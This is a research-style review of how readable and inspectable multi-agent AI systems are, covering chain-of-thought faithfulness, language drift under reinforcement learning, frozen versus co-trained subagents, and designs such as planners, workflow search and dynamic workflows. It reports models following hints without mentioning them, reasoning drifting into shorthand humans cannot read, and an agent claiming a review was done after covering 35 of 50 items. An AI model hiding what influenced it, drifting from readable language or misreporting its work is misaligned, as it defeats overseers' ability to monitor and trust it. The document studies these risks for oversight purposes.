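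The average in the last row combines two hints, and the benefit of separate contexts came almost entirely from one of them. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with subquestions in one context and 9.2 with subquestions in separate contexts. When every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its answer, the three methods barely differed.

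That benefit came from keeping the suggestion out of the calls that answered the subquestions. Breaking the question into parts was not enough, since answering the subquestions in one context did worse than chain of thought. The model still saw the original question when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers, which may explain the remaining loss.

A subagent with a fresh context is in a similar position. If the orchestrator asks it only to find the source of the error in the log, the lead developer's opinion can't affect how it reads the log. But if the orchestrator writes "confirm that the library is at fault", it passes that opinion on to the subagent. This is an inference from a question-answering experiment, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't test agents with tools.

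### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

Later work has mostly studied models trained to reason at length. Its experiments test one continuous chain of thought, so they don't show whether using separate contexts would still help.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. One hint gave the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases, a text hint moved the model to the wrong answer it suggested. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

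Models mentioned the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. They mentioned a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5% of cases. The remark about the calendar library is most like the professor's opinion, a kind of influence that models often don't mention.

These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether the reasoning treated the hint as part of the basis for the answer. A second method, which started with a search for key phrases, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor. Earlier, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for some of the difference.

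Using a rough keyword count, Young also found that the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but about 28.6% of the time in their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An orchestrator that receives only a subagent's result may therefore never see what influenced that result, even when the subagent wrote it down.

### Rewarding answers alone

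Rewarding a model for its final answer gives it no direct reason to write reasoning that reflects how it reached that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to assess the effect of such training on 40 puzzle-like tasks, mainly with the small model Qwen2.5-3B.

**Causal importance** measures how much the probability of the model's final answer changes when its reasoning is cut off at each point. A score of zero means that cutting makes no difference. **Sufficiency** measures whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, reaches the same answer from the reasoning with and without the original question. Any explicit statements of the answer are deleted from the reasoning first.

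Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, which involves making a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model answered more accurately after training, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate grids.

This is probably because the model didn't need to reason in writing on such tasks. When Yu and colleagues trained it to answer immediately, without written reasoning, it did about 5 points better on the tasks where both measures had ended up low, but 18 points worse on the others. The model can therefore learn to write a readable list of steps alongside an answer it already has.

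Training can also teach a model to rely on something it doesn't mention. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a 2026 paper, a model learned during ordinary reinforcement learning to follow a hint that was usually right. The model increasingly followed the hint, even when the hint was wrong, but rarely mentioned it. Several changes to the training made the model mention the hint much more often. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% with or without most of these changes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference. Young cites a more extreme result from Chen and colleagues, in which models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

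Other studies support the same conclusion, although their definitions of "faithful" vary. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often declined as models that read images and text were trained for accuracy. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds that rewarding small models only for their final answers increased unfaithful steps, even when those answers were right. In *FaithRL* (2026), standard training produced no meaningful change. Rewarding individual steps raised the share judged faithful from 51.4% to 82.5%, although a step can be judged faithful in this way without having caused the answer.

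Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise sufficiency and causal importance. The first was to show the model examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning began. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 examples raised sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65 and causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4. Accuracy also rose. The second was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same. Copying the question into the reasoning can inflate sufficiency, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed such copies. The models were small, so these results don't show whether either method works at the scale of the best current systems.

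### Does the writing become harder to read?

Reasoning can be faithful and still unreadable. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites an ARC Prize Foundation report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. Anyone reading the plan would first have to work out the notation.

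Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether training for results causes such changes. They trained three small models on school arithmetic, once to imitate written solutions and once with rewards for right answers. Three other models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. The researchers summarised the difference between the two training methods in a score, which is negative when the rewarded model's reasoning was harder to follow.

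| Model | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after reward training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 79% | +0.02 |

The gaps for Llama and Gemma remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, which is also when developers most need reinforcement learning. The evidence for that is thin because they tested only three models on one set of problems. They also compared against models that had just learned to copy clear solutions, so the results don't show that reward training made the writing worse than it was before.

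Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't show that a model's reasoning must become less readable for it to be more accurate, because their measure of drift compares the model with human language across both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that writes its reasoning exactly as they do but is wrong only once in a thousand attempts has a drift of about 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06, although its reasoning is just as readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers.

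Experiments differ on whether making a model's reasoning more readable lowers its performance. Sullivan and Koller note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered the model's performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped reasoning in the requested language altogether when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for using the right language fixed this with no loss of accuracy.

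Among finished models, more accurate ones tend to write reasoning that is slightly less useful to weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models parts of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models and checked whether they could finish the problems. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The models differ in many ways besides their training, so the correlation doesn't show what caused the difference in usefulness.

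### Do frozen subagents keep an orchestrator readable?

The orchestrators described earlier, such as the Conductor and Kimi K2.5, are trained while their subagents stay frozen. A frozen subagent can't learn a private code, so the orchestrator has to write subtasks that the subagent already understands. Since the subagent learned from human writing, those subtasks are likely to stay close to ordinary language that people can read.

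A simple game shows why the argument is plausible. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, describe an instructor that sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape in plain English, and e the probability that the executor does what the message means:

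```
success = i × e + (1 − i) × (1 − e)
```

There are two perfect solutions, which earn the same reward. Either both use English correctly (i = e = 1), or both reverse it (i = e = 0), so that "push blue" always means red.

If the executor is frozen at e = 0.7, the formula becomes 0.3 + 0.4i, so the instructor earns more by using English correctly. But if the frozen executor usually gets the messages backwards, with e = 0.3, the formula becomes 0.7 − 0.4i, and the instructor earns more by sending the wrong message. Freezing the executor therefore ties the instructor's messages to how that executor responds, so they keep their plain English meaning only if the executor usually interprets them that way.

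Jiao and colleagues ran the closest test with language models. They made two copies of Qwen3-4B, froze one (the "junior") and trained the other (the "senior") on competition maths. The two wrote each solution together, with a coin flip deciding which model wrote each word, and the senior earned a reward if the joint answer was right. To compare this senior with one trained alone, the researchers had each alternate reasoning steps with the junior. The table shows the share of problems solved within four attempts.

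| How the senior trained | Alone | Alternating with the junior | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| With the frozen junior | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The junior could also predict the second senior's wording more easily. Training with a frozen partner thus kept the reasoning usable by that partner, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about orchestrators, because sharing every sentence with a partner probably affects a model's wording much more than sending an occasional assignment does. Even the senior that trained alone kept 94.3% of its score, so its reasoning was still useful to the junior.

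A bigger weakness in the argument is that models can use some text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment by Jose (2025), in which removing unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably lowered performance. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but language models could still use almost as well. An orchestrator could learn to write assignments in a similar shorthand without any change to its subagents.

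The choice of subagents may affect this risk. K2.5's subagents are earlier versions of the same model and may share its odd habits. The Conductor's workers come from several companies, so shorthand that works for one may not work for the others. We might reasonably expect the Conductor to write plainer assignments, but no experiment described here compares the two arrangements. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor without the common penalty for moving away from the original model, and the subtasks they published are still in clear English. However, they didn't measure how well people understood the subtasks, and training lasted 200 steps, which may be too few for much drift.

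Training with frozen subagents also doesn't directly push an orchestrator to keep text readable if the subagents never see it. The Conductor writes a chain of thought before its list of subtasks, but the workers receive only the subtasks, so the chain of thought could become unreadable while every subtask stayed clear. Even a clear subtask doesn't show why the orchestrator chose it. "Check the date library" would be worded the same whether the error log or the lead developer's remark prompted it.

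### When all the agents learn together

If training can change the executor too, the pair can reach the game's reversed solution. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever i and e add up to less than 1 at the start. With e = 0.7 and i = 0.2, for example, the executor usually obeys English at first, but the instructor usually sends the wrong message, so training gradually teaches the executor to do the opposite of what it reads.

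They saw a milder version in a strategy game. The instructor chose from 500 fixed English commands, such as "attack with dragon", and the executor controlled the army. Both first learned from human players, then trained together to win. Because the list was fixed, the commands stayed grammatical, but their meanings shifted. The executor sometimes built a different kind of soldier from the one it was told to build. The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than most because spearmen were slightly stronger, so misreading the command helped win games.

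This kind of drift would be harder to notice than a strange shorthand, because someone reading the commands would find them clear but be wrong about what the executor was going to do. In the calendar repair, "run the tests" could come to mean "search the test files", and the plan would look the same as before. A reward for fluent English, which researchers have used against language drift since at least *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), wouldn't detect the change either.

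Jacob and colleagues partly reduced the drift by training one executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules. A private meaning that helps under one set of rules can hurt under another. They then paired the executors with an instructor that had learned only from people. The executor trained with three instructors won 60.7% of its games, compared with 48.4% for the one trained with a single instructor. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed across the kinds of unit, was 1.98 with three instructors and 2.98 with one.

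Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, likewise expected less drift when a speaker learned with a fixed listener than when the two learned together. All this work used small networks that predate today's agents. Current language models start out much better at English, which may make reversed meanings rare, but longer training would give them more time to drift. Applying these results to an orchestrator and its subagents is therefore an inference. A direct test would train the same orchestrator once with frozen subagents and once with learning ones, then ask people to predict, from each subagent's assignment alone, what it will do.

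## Can an agent be both adaptable and easy to inspect?

An agent can be both if a model writes a readable decomposition for each task and ordinary software carries it out. People can then read which steps will run and in what order. The model's work within each step stays hidden, and somebody has to find the time to read every new decomposition. Four designs combine adaptable and fixed parts in different ways:

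| Design | What the model or training produces | What stays fixed | When a person can check it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a symbolic planner | A formal version of the task, or missing methods | The actions and the planning procedure | Before the agent acts | Why the model wrote that version |
| Workflow search | A workflow that scored well on practice tasks | The workflow, once the search ends | Once, before release | Why it scored well |
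| A program for each task | A script that starts subagents | The script, once the run begins | Before each run, in some settings | Why the model chose that structure |
| Rules learned from runs | Rules for when to stop an agent | The rules, once training ends | Once, before release | Why the agent is failing |

### Translating a request for a planner

A symbolic planner needs a formal description of the facts, the goal and the available actions. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), people wrote the description of the actions, and a language model translated the facts and goal of each request into formal terms. The symbolic planner then found a plan, which the model translated into English.

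Suppose a user asks an agent to update the calendar's date library without changing the saved appointments. The model might produce this translation, shown here with two actions that a person has already described:

```
facts    library is outdated; appointments are in the old format
goal     library is current

install-new-version   result: library is current; appointments are in the new format
install-bug-fix       result: library is current
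```

The bug fix and the new version both achieve the stated goal, so the planner may choose the new version and convert every appointment. That plan satisfies the translated goal but isn't what the user wanted. Adding "appointments are in the old format" to the goal would leave the bug fix as the only option.

A person can find this mistake by comparing one line with the request, although a missing condition is easy to overlook. Some other mistakes are obvious because the planner returns no plan. In *LLM+P*, for example, the model sometimes made the problem unsolvable by leaving out a fact that the planner needed.

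### Filling gaps in a planner's rules

The hierarchical planner described earlier stopped at the outdated library because nobody had written a method for handling it. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) presents a planner that asks ChatGPT to split a task into subtasks when no written method applies.

Their main example is sending a package to another city. A hand-written method divides the job into a truck journey, a flight and a second truck journey, but the planner has no method for the flight. It sends ChatGPT the current situation, the available actions and the result that the flight should achieve. The reply might contain the first three of these lines:

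```
load-plane(package, plane, airport1)
fly(plane, airport1, airport2)
unload-plane(package, plane, airport2)
verify: package is at airport2
```

The planner adds the last line. This "verifier task" changes nothing, but planning can continue past it only if the package would be at the second airport. If ChatGPT's reply left out unloading the plane, the planner would reject it. Any plan the planner returns therefore achieves its tasks, provided that people described the actions and intended results correctly.

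Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that they also needed verifiers after hand-written methods. The methods worked well on their own, but combining them with ChatGPT's decompositions could produce plans that failed to reach the goal. Someone who read each method separately could easily have overlooked this problem.

The verifiers don't help the planner find a plan. ChatHTN could fail on a problem and then solve it on another attempt, so the researchers gave it five attempts at each problem.

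### Keeping the methods that work

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, extended ChatHTN to save each verified decomposition as a reusable method. The system works backwards from the intended result to find out what must be true at the start. For the package to end up at the second airport, it must be on a plane that flies there. To be on that plane, it must start at the same airport as the plane. The system then replaces the particular package, plane and airports with variables:

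```
plane-transport(package, A, B)
  if   the package and a plane are at airport A, and B is an airport
  do   load-plane, fly to B, unload-plane
```

To test this, the researchers wrote complete sets of methods for package delivery and for a drone that rescues survivors. They removed one method at a time and gave the planner ten random problems in each setting. With learning, the planner called GPT-4-turbo less often, which reduced the chances of a wrong reply, and it solved at least as many problems as before.

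Both versions did badly without the top-level method, because the model then had to write the whole plan itself. Successful delivery plans had about 50 to 80 actions. The researchers deleted the learned methods after each problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well a growing collection of them would work.

Such a collection could become hard to review. A method learned from a place with two survivors rescues exactly two, so a place with three needs another call and another method. Each method is readable, but a person might eventually face dozens of near-copies. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) notes as another limitation that this kind of system learns a method only when a search first needs it. A person therefore can't review the methods before the system starts work.

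In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), the model instead writes heuristics that guide the planner's search. All these designs still need actions with predictable effects, so they suit package delivery better than programming.

### Searching for a good workflow

Automated workflow search produces a fixed program by trial and error. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), known as ADAS, introduced an early version. A model writes a complete agent in Python, and software tests it on practice problems and saves the code and score in an archive. The model uses the archive to write another agent.

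A search for agent designs cost roughly $300 to $500. Spread over 10,000 later tasks, $300 adds three cents to each. Agents found on one set of maths problems also beat hand-designed agents on two other sets, by about 26 and 13 percentage points.

AFlow, also from 2024, searches more systematically. It starts from a workflow that scored well, has a model change it, and records whether the change improved the score. It can use ready-made parts, such as a vote among several answers or a step that reviews and revises a draft. Across six benchmarks, its workflows beat hand-designed methods by an average of 5.7%.

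More recent evidence is less favourable to automatically designed teams, which mostly did worse than a simple vote in the 2026 comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues described earlier.

The finished workflow is code, so a developer can read it and run software checks on it before release. But the search selects workflows by their scores on practice problems rather than by clarity, so a pointless step can survive if it doesn't lower the score. The code also doesn't show which steps produced the improvement. The workflow stops adapting when the search ends, so if none of the practice bugs involved an outdated library, it may have no step for handling one.

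### Writing a new program for each task

In its article on dynamic workflows, Anthropic argues that fixed workflows tend to be generic because they have to cover every unusual case. Dynamic workflows are scripts that Claude Code writes for individual tasks.

One purpose of these scripts is to stop the model from finishing early. Anthropic describes a security review in which an agent handles 35 of 50 items and then reports that the job is done. Like the enforced executors described earlier, a script can prevent this by looping through the items and starting a subagent for each one, including any the model would have missed.

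Here is a simplified script for checking a whole program for the calendar bug, modelled on the sample in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*:

```
const files = await agent("List every file that handles dates.")

const reports = await pipeline(files, file =>
  agent(`Check ${file} for the 29 February bug.`))

return reports.filter(Boolean)
```

The first command starts one subagent to find the files, and the second starts one for each file. When a subagent fails, its place in the results is empty, and `filter(Boolean)` in the last line removes empty places. If the subagent checking a file fails, that file therefore disappears from the results without a warning. The script is only a few lines long, but a reader needs to know this detail to see the problem. Anthropic's guide for hosted agents, *Multiagent orchestration*, suggests telling the agent to list any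 document it couldn't read as "not covered".

A larger example shows why the code itself is worth reading. In *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (Tuggle and Chan, 2026), a worked example that shares its title with the documentation, Claude checked ten claims in an invented company's report to investors. Claude wrote a 152-line script, and the run took two and a half minutes and cost $3.29. The overview describes a sceptical agent that challenges every verdict. But according to the instructions given to Claude and the later description of the script, only "confirmed" verdicts go to a sceptic, so if a checker wrongly decided that a claim had no source, no sceptic would review that decision. Someone who read only the overview would expect more checking than the script provides.

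Whether anyone has to approve the script depends on how the user runs Claude:

| Setting | Approval before a run |
|---|---|
| Manual mode, or automatic acceptance of edits | Every time, unless the user has waived it for a saved workflow |
| Auto mode | First time only, or never if the user has turned on "ultracode", which lets Claude decide when to use workflows |
| Permission checks bypassed | None |
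| Started by another program | No prompt, though permission rules still apply |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | None |

The approval prompt shows the planned phases, and the user can open the full script. The hosted service, Managed Agents, has had workflows in beta since 9 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). A developer can tell a hosted agent to describe its plan and wait for permission, but Anthropic warns that "nothing enforces this".

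During a run, the user can read each subagent's prompt, recent tool calls and result, and can stop the run. They can't give the script new instructions, so a company that wants approval between stages has to run each stage as a separate workflow. A user can also edit the script and relaunch it. Subagents that finished before the first changed step keep their results, and the rest run again.

A dynamic workflow can therefore adapt very well from one task to the next, but less well during a task. The script can branch and repeat, but only in ways Claude wrote in advance. If the calendar check shows that the real fault is in the billing system, an orchestrator that chooses its next step turn by turn can change direction immediately. Tuggle and Chan recommend ordinary subagents when the plan needs to change as results come in.

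### Learning when to stop an agent

Past runs can also supply readable rules. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* observes that multi-agent systems rarely turn a diagnosed failure into a change in how they work. SwarmExp, described earlier, does this with written advice, which an orchestrator can ignore. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, instead learn rules that software applies while an agent works. These rules determine when to stop a run that is probably failing, not how to divide the task.

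Each rule combines yes-or-no conditions that software can check in the trace. For example, a rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The researchers used a language model to generate the basic conditions, then added variations, such as different thresholds and time periods, for a total of 5,356 conditions. A search program then looked for a small set of rules that fired often in failed runs and less often in successful ones. The search produced seven rules that use ten conditions, mostly about repeated failures, tool errors, editing and testing.

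A successful agent can also hit a few errors, so one firing isn't enough to stop a run. The software keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and changes after every step:

```
if any rule fires:   evidence × e^λ / (1 − p + p × e^λ)
if no rule fires:    evidence × 1 / (1 − p + p × e^λ)
```

Here p is the reference rate at which rules fire, and λ sets how much each step changes the score. In 31 of the 34 successful training runs, the share of steps on which a rule fired never rose above 68% after the first 50 steps. In 59 of the 146 failed runs, it never fell below 88%. The researchers set p halfway between these two limits, at 0.78, and λ came to about 0.33. With these values, a step on which a rule fires raises the score by about 6.5%, and any other step lowers it by about 23%.

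The software stops the run when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps, even if a rule fires on every one. If rules fire on 90% of steps, it takes about 150 steps. If they fire on less than about 81%, the score tends to fall. The method therefore catches only long runs with persistent problems.

Chen and colleagues tested the rules on 120 software bugs with a small coding model, Ministral 3 8B:

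| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs stopped early | 0 of 98 | 29 of 98 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 0 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Bugs fixed | 22 | 19 |
| Tokens used | 100% | 65.5% |

The success rate among finished runs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the agent fixed three fewer bugs. It used about 24% fewer tokens per fixed bug. Whether that reduction justifies the lost fixes depends on the value of a fix. The 13.6% rate of mistaken stops is uncertain because it comes from only 22 successful runs; in training, the rate was 2.9%.

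The researchers prove limits on both mistaken stops and missed failures. They assume that future runs resemble past ones and that replacing some training runs wouldn't change the monitor's behaviour much. A new model that behaves differently could break the first assumption without making the rules any less readable.

A developer can review these rules once and apply them to every run. Software calculates each condition from the trace, so the same trace always gives the same result. XAgents, a system from Yang and colleagues, instead writes rules during a run, such as "if the task belongs to history, ask the history expert". The rule is easy to read, but it depends on a language model's judgement of whether the task's connection to history is "High", "Medium" or "Low", which is not easy to inspect.

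### What if there is too much to read?

Code can be too long for anyone to check even when each line is readable. This is a more serious problem for what agents produce than for the scripts that coordinate them. A loop is the same length whether it runs 10 times or 1,000, so a script that checks ten claims could check hundreds without growing much.

The work itself does grow. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how a developer used workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Hundreds of agents produced about 750,000 lines in eleven days. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks, to read them. The developer relied on two reviewing agents for each file and on the existing tests, 99.8% of which passed. A person could confirm from the workflow that every file was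 due to get two reviews, but not that the reviews were good.

Reviewing many short scripts can also take a long time. If each one takes ten minutes to review and a company runs 60 new ones a day, the reviews take ten hours a day. Saving a script lets people review it once and run it many times. In Claude Code, users can choose not to be asked again about a saved workflow, but the approval prompt doesn't offer that choice for a script Claude has just written for the current task. However, a saved script is less adaptable because it was written for an earlier task.

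Designers can also limit how much people have to read. Chen and colleagues allowed at most eight rules with eight conditions each, so nobody would have to read more than 64 conditions. A tight limit may exclude a more accurate set of rules. Anthropic suggests comparing a new script with the one from a previous run, which lets a reviewer concentrate on the changes. Automatic checks like those described earlier for fixed workflows can also search a long script for known types of faults.

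An adaptable agent can therefore still produce readable plans, but there will be more of them to read. A reviewer with ten minutes should start with the lines that discard results, end loops or handle failures. In the calendar script, for example, the last line hides unchecked files.
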